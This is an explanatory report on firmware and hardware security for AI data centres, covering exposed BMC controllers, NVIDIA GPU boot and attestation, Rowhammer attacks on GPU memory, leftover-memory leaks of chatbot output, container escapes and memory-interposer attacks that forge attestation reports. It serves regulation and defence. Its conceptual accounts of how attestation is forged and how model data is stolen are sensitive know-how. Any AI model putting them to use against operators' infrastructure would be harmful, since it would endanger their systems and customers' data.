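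| BlackLotus, 2023 | UEFI start-up process on PCs | Loaded malware before Windows despite Secure Boot | No, the malware was on the disk |
| CVE-2024-54085, by June 2025 | AMI BMC firmware | Exploited a login bypass | Not public |

The publicly known flaw CVE-2024-54085 affected MegaRAC, BMC firmware that the US company AMI supplies to many server makers. It let an attacker bypass the login and take control of the server remotely. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software*, the attacker could then install ransomware, tamper with firmware, trap the server in endless restarts or damage it physically with excess voltage. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

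Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Many more affected machines were presumably on internal networks, which Shodan could not scan. A flaw in MegaRAC can affect several server brands at once. runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities* lists AMD, Arm, HPE and Dell among the companies whose servers had earlier MegaRAC flaws, three of which Eclypsium reported in December 2022.

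On 25 June 2025 CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. This is the best official evidence that attacks on BMC firmware happen outside the laboratory. The listing doesn't include the number of victims or establish that the attackers changed any firmware.

*24,000 Data Center Servers Sit Wide Open* (2026), a security company's July blog post, describes ransom notes on some of roughly 24,000 exposed BMCs, including one at a maker of car parts. The notes show that intruders got in, but the intruders probably didn't need to alter the firmware, because a password would have been enough.

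The list of altered firmware may be short because attackers rarely bother, since easier methods work, or because victims rarely find it, since few of them look. The cases don't show which explanation is right. iLOBleed wiped disks, which an owner is likely to notice, but an implant that quietly copied a company's model would give the company much less reason to investigate. None of the public reports identifies an AI cluster as a victim, so the case for special rules for AI clusters relies on their value as targets and the similarity of their equipment to servers that attackers have already hit.

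### How many controllers are exposed

In August 2026 Moore presented a large study of BMCs at the Black Hat security conference. He founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices and their weaknesses, so the company benefits if more organisations worry about BMCs. However, his slides give enough detail to judge the method.

For the internet scan, Moore's team combined 79 Shodan searches into a list of 170,869 addresses. The team then sent harmless requests to 63 network ports that management devices commonly use, and applied 148 rules to the replies to identify each device. Of the 126,151 addresses that answered, the team classed 83,659 as BMCs and 27,796 (about 22%) as decoys that security researchers had set up to attract attackers. A device with 12 or more open ports, for example, counted as a decoy. If the team had not filtered out the decoys, it would have greatly overstated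 the number of servers at risk.

TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported more than 86,000 baseboard management controllers (BMCs) exposed to the internet, 54% of them with at least one critical vulnerability. A second scan covered 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks and found critical vulnerabilities in nearly 29%. Other news reports give slightly different totals. The internal figures come from corporate inventories, presumably those of runZero's customers, so they may not represent companies in general. Neither scan shows how many of the servers run AI.

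The widely repeated figure, reported by TechSpot, of up to 75,000 exposed controllers with a password flaw in IPMI looks wrong. The flaw, known since 2013, gives anyone who asks a scrambled form of the password, which they can use to check guesses offline. In Moore's internet scan, only 40,634 addresses answered IPMI at all, and he counted 24,129 with this flaw, close to the 24,000 in the July blog post.

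IPMI's specification requires the behaviour that causes the flaw, so a maker cannot patch it and still follow the specification. If the server allows it, an operator can switch IPMI off and use its replacement, Redfish. But Redfish also has flaws, and about 85,000 of the scanned addresses responded to Redfish requests.

Moore also disclosed more than a dozen new vulnerabilities in products from HPE, Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Huawei and others. Some affect OpenBMC and the versions of it used by NVIDIA and the Chinese server maker H3C, so they are directly relevant to AI servers. Moore's team tested findings on nine physical servers as well as in simulation. In September, runZero's *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login-bypass and privilege-escalation flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software. These are demonstrations by researchers and do not show that criminals have exploited the flaws.

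Many of the new flaws also require the attacker to log in first, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Each is less alarming on its own, but an attacker may be able to combine one with a smaller flaw or a guessed password. Moore found 694 HPE controllers in service that still used the factory password. Six were on the public internet, and the rest were inside their owners' networks. At least 269 of the 694 were running the last firmware version that HPE released for iLO 4, so they would have met a rule that required only the latest firmware.

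### Stolen passwords and isolated networks

A sceptic could accept that firmware attacks are possible but doubt that they justify a separate rule. Most intrusions begin with stolen credentials or a flaw in ordinary software, so an organisation with limited money might do better to spend it on preventing those.

Verizon's annual report on data breaches gives this objection some support, though less than it used to. In the 2025 edition, credential abuse was still the most common way in, with exploited vulnerabilities close behind, according to Eclypsium. By the 2026 edition, exploited vulnerabilities had overtaken credential abuse. This doesn't show that BMC attacks are common. The sharp rise in the 2025 edition involved VPNs and other devices at the edge of the network. The sceptic is probably still right that few intrusions start in a server's firmware.

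Figures on how intruders first get in do not cover what they do afterwards. An intruder may steal an employee's password, gain administrator rights on a server and then move into its BMC. The breach would count as credential abuse, but resetting the password would leave the intruder in place. Better password security would prevent some of these attacks, but it would not help an operator find or remove an intruder who was already in the BMC.

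A stronger alternative is to isolate the management network by connecting BMCs to a separate network that only administrators can reach, usually through a VPN. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends this for BMCs that lack patches. BTW Media points out that operators have known about isolation for years, and Supermicro advises customers in its security guide not to expose the controller to the internet. Isolation often takes only firewall rules and changes to network switches, so it costs far less than new servers. A federal directive of June 2023 already requires a version of it in the US, giving civilian agencies 14 days to take exposed management interfaces off the internet or put them behind strong access controls.

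Isolation would protect most of the 83,659 BMCs in Moore's internet scan from outsiders, and probably would have stopped many of the ransomware attacks on exposed controllers. It also helps against the EDK II flaw if the operator protects the network that servers boot from. An organisation of any size that has not done this would gain more from it than from elaborate firmware checks.

Attackers may still be able to reach the BMC in several ways. In some servers, the BMC shares a network port with the main server, and the firewall rules for that port may have been written only for the server. An attacker can also use one compromised BMC to attack others on the same management network, which in a GPU cloud may connect thousands of servers, according to InfoQ (2026). An attacker already on the server may also reach the BMC through the channel that lets the operating system manage it.

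To address these routes, Moore advises operators to disable IPMI first, then close the channel from the server's operating system. He then recommends a unique username and password for each device, a separate virtual network for each BMC where possible, and a dedicated network port. Most of these steps are changes to settings, so even an organisation with a few servers could plausibly be required to take them.

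Changing settings cannot close every route of attack. Two common BMC chips, the AST2400 and AST2500, shipped with direct paths from the main processor into the controller's memory. Researchers made this public in January 2019, but affected parts remained on sale for years, and only the firmware can switch the paths off. A cloud company that rents whole servers to strangers gives each of them the administrator rights needed to try such a path, so it has good reason to check and rewrite the BMC firmware before the next customer arrives. A hospital with one GPU server, no outside tenants and a well-isolated BMC has much less reason to do so.

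## GPU firmware, and the attacks a firmware rule would and would not stop

A data-centre GPU stores only some of its firmware on its board, unlike a BMC, which stores all of it in its own memory chips. The server's driver supplies the rest when the GPU starts, and an NVIDIA GPU checks the maker's signature on that firmware before running it. Many of the best-known attacks on GPUs work without tampering with the firmware. They exploit faults in memory chips, data that an earlier program left behind, or bugs in ordinary software.

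### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructs much of the start-up process of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. It studies the GPU's support for confidential computing, a mode that aims to protect a customer's data even from the company running the server. The customer's work runs in an encrypted virtual machine, and encryption also protects data passing between that machine and the GPU.

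They describe three control processors inside the GPU:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the GPU and manages its resources. It communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel driver, the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) erases a customer's data from GPU memory in confidential mode, and probably also produces the GPU's attestation reports.

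The GPU starts in roughly this order:

1. The external root of trust, if the server has one, checks the FSP's firmware. Read-only code inside the FSP checks it too.
2. The driver takes two firmware images from its own files and places them in the server's ordinary memory. One is a small loader and the other is the GSP's main program.
3. The driver tells the FSP where the loader is, and sends its hash, public key and signature.
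4. The FSP copies the loader, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets the loader run.
5. The loader copies the main program into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts the GSP.
6. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's forum.

The copying in steps 4 and 5 matters because malicious software could swap an image between the check and the fetch if the GPU checked it in the server's memory and fetched it afterwards. The order may change between GPU generations. Blackwell is the generation after the H100's, and driver code suggests that its SEC2 can start the GSP instead of the FSP doing so.

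### What the driver can change

The driver selects which firmware version to load and calculates how much GPU memory to reserve for it, but it cannot alter the firmware images without invalidating NVIDIA's signature. Rollback protection still matters because an older version would also have a valid signature.

NVIDIA usually ships the GSP firmware with the driver, so installing a new driver usually updates it too. An inventory that listed only the firmware stored on the GPU's board would miss one of the GPU's most important programs. Shipping the firmware with the driver also makes it harder for an attacker to keep access. If someone tampered with the GSP image on the server's disk, the GPU should reject it, and a clean reinstall would replace it. Firmware stored on the board, such as the GPU's start-up code (the VBIOS), remains after a reinstall.

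Outside confidential mode, an administrator on the server can read and change the GPU's memory and control registers directly. An intruder with administrator rights can therefore copy a model out of the GPU without altering its firmware. This gives intruders less reason to attack GPU firmware on ordinary servers, since altering it would be much harder and would often gain them little.

Confidential mode closes most of this access. Gu and colleagues scanned a 16-megabyte window of the H100's registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value, compared with only 0.02% in confidential mode, which left 1,042 readable fields. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, and the researchers called on the company to explain why these fields stay visible.

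### What the researchers could not inspect

The GPU's firmware is closed-source and runs inside the chip, so Gu and colleagues had to infer its behaviour. They recorded the traffic between NVIDIA's software and the control processors, then compared it with the company's patents, talks and forum posts. These sources sometimes conflict. For example, NVIDIA assigned attestation to the FSP in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents.

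The researchers also could not see how the GSP hands over to SEC2. CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which most AI programs use the GPU, is partly closed too, so they marked the protection of its data transfers as unknown. They could test confidential mode with only one of their server's eight H100s at a time. The study is good evidence that NVIDIA's design requires signed firmware, but it can't show that the firmware, or the code that checks it, is free of exploitable bugs.

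It did find weaknesses in the parts the team could observe. The driver and the GSP encrypt the contents of their messages but leave much of the surrounding information readable, including the positions of the next messages to read and write. Someone controlling the server could follow the GPU's activity and might be able to make it repeat or skip commands. The duration of a transfer also revealed something about its size. The team reported these findings to NVIDIA. The weaknesses are in genuine NVIDIA code, so every signature would still be valid.

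### AMD's GPUs and Google's TPUs

AMD describes a broadly similar design. In AMD's promotional interview *Helping Secure GPUs That Advance AI* (2025), its security architect Nathan Nadarajah lists a root of trust in the chip and secure start-up from power-on, and says that outside reviewers examine the hardware and firmware under an industry programme. He doesn't name the control processors or give their start-up order. AMD publishes documentation for the firmware that schedules work on its GPUs but does not allow modified versions, as Lu, Deng and colleagues note in *MOLE* (2025). Owners of either company's GPUs must therefore rely on the maker to write and fix this code.

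Google's TPUs, its own AI chips, differ mainly in who runs them. Most are in Google's own data centres, and customers rent them through its cloud. Google can therefore write, install and check the firmware without involving another company, and customers would have to treat TPU firmware security as an inherited control. Google has described a security chip, Titan, that checks firmware when its servers start, but that doesn't establish how the control processors inside a TPU check their own code.

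### Altered firmware on a mobile GPU

Lu and colleagues attacked an Arm Mali GPU that ran its firmware without any signature check. Mali GPUs are common in phones, and their driver runs on about 45% of Android devices, according to Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025). Each newer Mali GPU has a small controller that schedules its work, and the operating system supplies the controller's firmware.

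The researchers assumed an attacker who already controlled the operating system and was targeting data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that should stay private even from such an attacker. They altered the controller's firmware to write a recognisable value into ordinary memory and then into protected memory, and both writes succeeded. Altered firmware could therefore read a customer's data after the system had decrypted it for the GPU.

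Hasan (2025) reports in *FAARM* that the attack, called MOLE, could copy protected data at more than 40 megabytes per second and change an AI model's results while everything looked normal. At that speed, copying a 4-gigabyte model, which might fit on a phone, would take about 100 seconds.

One difficulty in fixing this, according to Lu and colleagues, is that verifying the firmware inside a protected environment would involve about 60,000 lines of firmware-related code. Some of the environments they attacked are deliberately kept to about 5,000 lines, because any trusted line could contain a flaw. They also found that Arm's firmware reaches developers through other companies, some of which post it on GitHub, where a convincing fake could mislead people.

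Hasan's proposed defence, FAARM, avoids most of that extra code by checking only who made the firmware. The secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, verifies the maker's signature, rejects older versions, and locks the firmware's memory so that nobody can replace the code after the check. In tests, FAARM blocked altered firmware and attempts to overwrite firmware it had already approved. The check took 1.34 milliseconds on average.

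However, Hasan measured this in a software emulation on Google Colab, a rented computing service, not on a Mali chip. The result suggests that the cryptography adds very little overhead, as expected for a single signature. The defence also needs the monitor to lock the controller's memory, and the result doesn't show that every Mali device allows this. Arm and the device makers would also have to agree on who signs the firmware.

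Hasan says the problem affects cloud accelerators as well as phones. But the H100 already does much of what FAARM proposes, so MOLE is better evidence of what happens without firmware signing than of a vulnerability in current data-centre GPUs.

### Evidence of malicious firmware on data-centre GPUs

Public evidence that attackers have put malicious firmware on data-centre GPUs is weak, and appears to consist mainly of warnings. By contrast, at least one such attack on BMCs, iLOBleed, is well documented. Gould (2026), in *GPUs, the next frontier for security professionals*, warned of a "forever compromise" in which an attacker controls the card and keeps that control after a reinstall. The talk's slides link this to a flaw in NVIDIA's software for sharing a GPU between virtual machines, but give no technical detail and name no victim. Gould is lead engineer at Stealthium, which is developing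 threat detection for GPUs and so benefits from such concern.

The slides also mention CoffeeLoader, malware that decrypts its code on the GPU to evade security software on the main processor. It uses the GPU as an ordinary program would, so a firmware check would not detect it.

The lack of documented cases of altered GPU firmware is only mildly reassuring, because owners cannot easily inspect closed firmware. But attackers also have less reason to alter GPU firmware than BMC firmware, since administrator rights on an ordinary server already give them access to the GPU's memory. Altered GPU firmware would be more useful for attacking confidential computing or spying on the next customer to rent the same machine, so strong firmware checks help most in those settings.

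### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks flip bits by rapidly reading one row of memory cells, which can drain charge from nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first such attack on a separate graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. The attack produced eight bit flips across four banks, or sections, of the card's memory.

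Even one flip can ruin a model. Many AI models store each weight, the numbers they learn in training, in a 16-bit format:

$$w = \pm\, 2^{\,e-15} \times (1 + f)$$

Here $f$ is a fraction and $e$ is an exponent stored in five bits. Changing the highest of those bits from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311, which dominates the calculations around it.

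The researchers tested the attack on five image-recognition models. In the worst case for each model, a single flip in the highest exponent bit cut accuracy to about 0.1% or less, from 80% in one model. Flips in the fraction bits made almost no difference. Each try hit a different weight, so the attack took up to 50 tries per model, but eight were enough on average to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

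GPUHammer assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on one GPU and that error-correcting memory (ECC) is off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single wrong bit. It would have stopped this attack but would have slowed AI programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA therefore recommended ECC as the main defence.

A year later, the Toronto group showed that ECC was not enough on the same card. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a more intense access pattern and tested it on four workstation GPUs, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, they produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 in GPUHammer.

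The number of flips is decisive because this kind of ECC repairs one wrong bit in each 16-byte block. It can detect two wrong bits but not repair them, and three may mislead it into making a false repair. If $n$ flips land at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

The four banks tested on the A5000 had about 94,000 flips among 16.8 million blocks, so the formula predicts about 265 double flips. The team found 306, plus two triple flips. For GPUHammer's eight flips, the same formula gives about a one-in-a-million chance of even one double flip.

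With error-correcting memory (ECC) on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error about once an hour on the A6000. Each error forced a reset, and together the resets could make a rented GPU unavailable for more than five hours a day. After about four days of preparation, an ordinary user's program could also gain full control of the server in under two minutes. One of the two methods for doing this requires a common memory protection, the IOMMU, to be off, but the other works with it on.

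Lin and colleagues tested GPUThor with ECC enabled on only one of their four GPUs, the A6000, because the cloud provider of the other three didn't offer the setting. Their tests therefore don't support the claim in The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* that the attack gives full control of the server with ECC enabled on all four.

Neither study produced bit flips on the GPUs it tested with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the type used in the H100 and most other large AI accelerators. GPUHammer's HBM test used the A100. HBM may resist these access patterns, or its built-in error correction may hide the flips, so the result does not prove that such GPUs are safe. But the demonstrated risk falls mainly on workstation cards, which smaller organisations may well rent or own.

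### Data left in memory

LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, exposes data without damaging memory. GPUs have small, fast areas called local memory, which successive programs reuse. The affected GPUs did not clear these areas between programs, so a second program could read what the first had left there.

*LeftoverLocals* (Trail of Bits, 2024) demonstrated this on a chatbot. One user asked a language model questions while an attacker's program on the same GPU reconstructed the answers. An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time it ran a piece of the model, or about 181 megabytes per question for a model with 7 billion parameters. That was enough to recover the answer accurately.

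According to SecurityWeek, the flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, but apparently not those from NVIDIA, Intel or Arm. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's remedy, a new operating mode for supported products that stops programs from running side by side and clears the memory between them. This mode may slow a GPU shared between customers, because their programs must take turns. It is less necessary on a GPU with only one trusted user.

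### Flaws in containers and drivers

In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to the GPU. Containers package a program with the files it needs, and cloud companies use them to keep customers' programs apart on a shared server. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how a malicious container could escape and gain full control of the server. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

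This attack was much easier than Rowhammer. According to Techzine's *Critical vulnerability NVIDIAScape threatens AI ecosystem*, it needed only three lines of code, and Wiz estimated that 37% of cloud environments had the vulnerable software. An attacker would still have had to run a container in one of those environments. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, according to TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025), and a software upgrade fixed it.

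Drivers are another frequent weak point, because they accept requests from ordinary programs while running with high privileges. Google says most exploits of Android kernel drivers since 2021 have targeted the GPU driver. Phones differ from data centres, but GPU drivers in both handle untrusted requests in a similar way.

Some attacks combine a hardware fault with a driver flaw. GPUBreach, another Toronto project, uses Rowhammer to corrupt the GPU's records of where it keeps data, which gives the attacker access to all of the GPU's memory. It then exploits driver flaws to take over the server, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. Fixing the driver could block the server takeover, but the GPU's memory would still be vulnerable to Rowhammer.

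### Which measures would have helped

The table asks whether each of three common firmware measures would have prevented these attacks. It assumes that the measures themselves worked properly.

| Case | Cause | Signed firmware | Attestation | Prompt firmware updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOLE | Controller firmware without a signature check | Yes, if the device enforced the check | Yes, if trusted code outside the controller measured the firmware and the owner acted on the result | No, an attacker could alter the new version too |
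| Readable control data in NVIDIA's confidential mode | Design of genuine code | No | No | Yes, if NVIDIA changes the design; the driver would need updating too |
| GPUHammer | Memory chips | No | Only if the report showed that ECC was off | No |
| GPUThor | Memory chips | No | No | No, though a driver change might block one route to the server |
| GPUBreach | Memory chips and driver flaws | No | No | No, but driver updates could protect the server |
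| LeftoverLocals | Memory not cleared between programs | No | No | Yes, where the maker's fix is in firmware |
| NVIDIAScape | Container software | No | No | No, the toolkit needed updating |

Signing would have stopped only MOLE. In the other cases, the GPU ran the firmware its maker intended. "GPU security" and "GPU firmware security" are therefore different requirements, and a rule has to specify which one it imposes. An operator could pass an audit of GPU firmware while running a container toolkit that lets any customer take over the server. To stop the other attacks, a rule would also need to cover driver and container updates, ECC, memory clearing, and when unrelated customers may share a GPU.

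Firmware measures can still limit what happens after one of these attacks. NVIDIAScape and GPUThor both give the attacker control of the server's operating system, and from there the attacker may be able to reach the BMC. Signed BMC firmware and an independent check would not have prevented the break-in, but they could stop the attacker from keeping access after the operating system is reinstalled.

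The two requirements also overlap in practice. Because NVIDIA distributes GSP firmware with its driver, a deadline for GPU firmware updates would often require operators to install a new driver, which might also fix driver flaws. The Container Toolkit is a separate package, so a deadline for "GPU firmware" alone would not cover it, although NVIDIAScape was among the easiest of these attacks to carry out and the easiest to fix.

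## What firmware attestation proves and what it leaves open

A binding rule on firmware needs evidence that an auditor can check. An auditor cannot read the code inside a GPU, and an operator's update records show only what the operator meant to install. Attestation is the main candidate for this evidence because the device measures its own firmware and signs the result with a key that the operator doesn't hold.

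On NVIDIA's GPUs, attestation is part of confidential computing. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a program has to decrypt the data to use it, and the operator can then read it from memory. Confidential computing keeps that memory encrypted with keys that the operator's software never has. Intel's version for its processors is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on Blackwell GPUs the encryption also covers the links between GPUs. The customer has to trust the processor and the GPU instead of the operator's software, and should use attestation to check both before sending them anything secret.

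### One GPU attestation, step by step

Gu and colleagues traced the attestation procedure on an H100. The verifier, the program that requests and checks the report, ran inside the customer's virtual machine.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU includes the nonce in the report it signs, as *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
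2. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. Two come from the GPU, one for its attestation key and one for the identity key that NVIDIA burned into the chip. The driver supplies the other three, which lead up to NVIDIA's root certificate. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier uses its own copy. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
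3. The GPU sends its report, signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. It also identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up code.
4. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, checks NVIDIA's signature on the files and compares them with the records.
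5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state, in which it accepts work. The owner of an AI model can also withhold the key that decrypts the model until this point.

The GPU derives its attestation key by combining a secret fused into the chip with hashes of some of its firmware. If someone changed that firmware, the GPU would derive a different key, which would no longer match the old certificate.

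An outside auditor would have to choose the nonce and check the signature independently. Otherwise the auditor would have only the operator's word that an on-site verifier returned a pass.

### A matching and a mismatching record

In March 2026, a user of NVIDIA's attestation software published a failed result from an H100 rented from Google's cloud. In *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP*, lripoll96 (2026) reported that the GPU passed the checks on its nonce, signature, certificates and versions, but record 9 did not match. The table shows the first four bytes of each 48-byte value. The user published only the mismatch, so the values for record 8 are invented to illustrate a match.

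| Record | Reference value begins | Measured value begins | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (invented values) | 71d90c5e | 71d90c5e | Match |
| 9 (published values) | 4b3ed0f8 | c80a9b62 | Mismatch |

The verifier tests only whether the two values are equal, so one altered setting would look the same as a completely different program. A single mismatch fails the whole attestation.

This failure was probably not caused by an attack. It appeared after reboots, with the same two values each time, and went away when the user fully stopped and restarted the virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists it as a known issue that Google and NVIDIA are working to fix. The user also asked what record 9 measures, which is hard to find out without documentation. NVIDIA publishes a description of each record for its ConnectX-8 network card, in *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based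 Reference Measurement Sharing*, so it could presumably do the same for GPUs.

Repairs can cause mismatches too. NVIDIA permanently switches off faulty memory channels in some GPUs of the H100's generation, which changes their measurements. These healthy GPUs may fail attestation with older drivers, according to an NVIDIA advisory.

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users with a mismatch to reset the GPU, reload the driver and try again. If the GPU still fails, they should stop using it and tell the machine's owner. A legal rule could similarly require the operator to keep the GPU out of service until it finds and documents the cause. This would make it harder for operators to dismiss an attack as a glitch, without punishing them for mismatches caused by NVIDIA's own repairs, as a rule that treated every mismatch as a breach would.

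### What a pass shows

Passing attestation shows that a chip with a genuine NVIDIA identity key answered this challenge, and that the firmware and settings it measured match the values NVIDIA published for those versions. It doesn't show that the firmware is free of bugs. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, also distinguishes identifying the code a machine has loaded from showing that the code is correct.

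A pass also does not show that the server's GPU kernel driver is unmodified. NVIDIA calls some of its reference values "driver" measurements, but a user on the company's forum modified the kernel driver and found that attestation still passed. According to the answer in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, these values cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The customer has to check the driver separately, as part of the virtual machine. Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot for this, since it allows only signed drivers to load.

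The GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the server's BMC, network cards or drives, which need separate reports. It also doesn't establish where the GPU is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes this point and adds that NVIDIA's method requires data-centre hardware, so a tenant on a consumer card can't use it. A rule requiring attestation from every GPU would exclude some hardware that smaller organisations use.

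### Genuine firmware with a known flaw

The UAE Cyber Security Council's *Security Updates* (March 2025) warned of a flaw, rated 8.1 out of 10 for severity, in the management controller (HMC) of NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper systems. The vulnerable firmware was NVIDIA's own, so it would have matched NVIDIA's fingerprint for that version.

The usual response is to set a minimum firmware version. A May 2026 draft from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, takes this approach (Spina, Warner and colleagues, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*). Its verifier rejects anything older, even if the device itself would accept it.

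NVIDIA can withdraw a firmware version by revoking the certificate behind its reference values. The Python edition of NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to switch to another version when this happens. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists downgrades from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier as unsupported, but this doesn't establish that the hardware would refuse the older version.

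Requiring a minimum firmware version helps only after someone has found a flaw and the maker has fixed it. Between the discovery and the fix, the operator must either keep using firmware with a known weakness or stop work. Attestation can still show the operator which machines have the affected version during this period. It doesn't help with flaws that nobody knows about, like the one that sat in the shared UEFI code for 18 years.

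### A device altered after the check

A server may run for weeks after it passes attestation. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by NVIDIA staff, describes existing GPU attestation as limited to checks when code is loaded. The paper reproduces an attack in which a program writes past the end of a memory area and so redirects code already running on the GPU. The attack leaves the original program file intact, so a check at loading would pass.

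Their system, WarpGuard, records the path that a GPU program takes and compares it with the permitted paths. It detected the attack, but they tested it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for devices such as robots, and assumed that the operating system and GPU driver were trustworthy. It monitors users' programs, not the GPU's firmware. WarpGuard shows that checks during operation are possible, but a regulator couldn't yet require it in a data centre.

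MITRE's framework addresses the same gap by repeating checks. It has three layers of evidence, covering the hardware and firmware, the software loaded onto the machine, and the behaviour of the running system. The system repeats the third layer's checks every 60 seconds by default. If a server sends no evidence for twice that long, the system treats this as a failure. After any failure, the system withdraws the server's keys, and the draft recommends building a replacement instead of repairing the server in place.

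Repeated checks limit how long an intruder can work unnoticed, but even with checks a minute apart, an intruder could copy 75 gigabytes between them over a 10-gigabit-per-second network link.

The framework is also weaker on GPUs than its title suggests. The 60-second checks cover the operating system's core and the programs running on the main processor. GPU firmware is checked in the first layer, which mainly covers the state at start-up. An operator could request a new GPU report every minute, but this would reveal later tampering only if the GPU measured its firmware again instead of signing the old fingerprints. Spina and colleagues note that makers have not yet standardised data on how a GPU behaves while it runs.

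Frequent checks would also make false alarms expensive. Each GPU in a server needs its own report under the draft, and one failure fails the whole server. Suppose an operator checked eight GPUs every minute, and one check in 10,000 failed for a harmless reason. The expected number of false failures per server per day would be

$$8 \times 1{,}440 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 1.15$$

Each of these would take the keys away from a healthy server, possibly in the middle of a training run. The record 9 fault suggests that harmless failures are a real problem, though no public data show how common they are.

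The framework is a draft for public comment, at version 0.9.6, and is not binding. Its GPU section is guidance only. MITRE wrote the framework with the companies Fr0ntierX and Invary. Invary sells software for checking running systems, so it would benefit if the third layer became standard.

### An attacker with a memory interposer

An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker record the traffic between the memory and the processor. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that used one to forge attestation reports. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built the interposer for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

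The recorded traffic is encrypted, but the encryption has a weakness. Data $m$ at memory address $a$, under a fixed key $K$, becomes

$$C = E_K(a, m)$$

so the same data at the same address always looks the same. When Intel's software signs with its secret key, it first fills a table with known values and then looks up entries according to the digits of a secret number. The researchers recorded how each table entry looked when encrypted and watched which ones the processor read back. This revealed the secret number piece by piece, and from it they obtained the key.

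With that key, they could sign a report for a virtual machine that had no protection at all. A post on an Ethereum research forum, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says this takes about 15 minutes and describes a forged report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense. The Intel machines were fully updated. The team also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors.

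The attack broke GPU attestation without extracting the GPU's key or altering its firmware. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the checks while running GPU work without protection. This worked because NVIDIA's system relies on the confidential virtual machine to connect the GPU's report to the right server, and they could forge that machine's report. The H100's memory is inside the chip package, where there is no slot for an interposer. Opening the package would probably destroy the chip, according to Gu and colleagues, and NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing resists such attacks.

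MITRE's draft calls for related nonces in the processor's and GPU's reports, so that nobody can reuse an old report from another device. This probably wouldn't stop the TEE.fail attack, because an attacker who can forge the processor's report could forward each new challenge to a genuine GPU elsewhere and send back its answer.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM, another 2025 interposer attack, to a weakness in the processor's encryption hardware. A proper fix requires new hardware, and Intel has indicated that it can't repair current processors with a microcode update. AMD announced no planned mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it does not intend SEV-SNP to withstand physical attacks.

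The available defenses therefore restrict who can touch the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes adding a signature from a security chip certified by a cloud provider, to show that the server belongs to that provider. Customers can also keep a list of specific processors in guarded buildings and accept reports only from those. Either way, customers must trust the cloud provider's guards and locks, even though confidential computing was meant to reduce how much they have to trust the provider.

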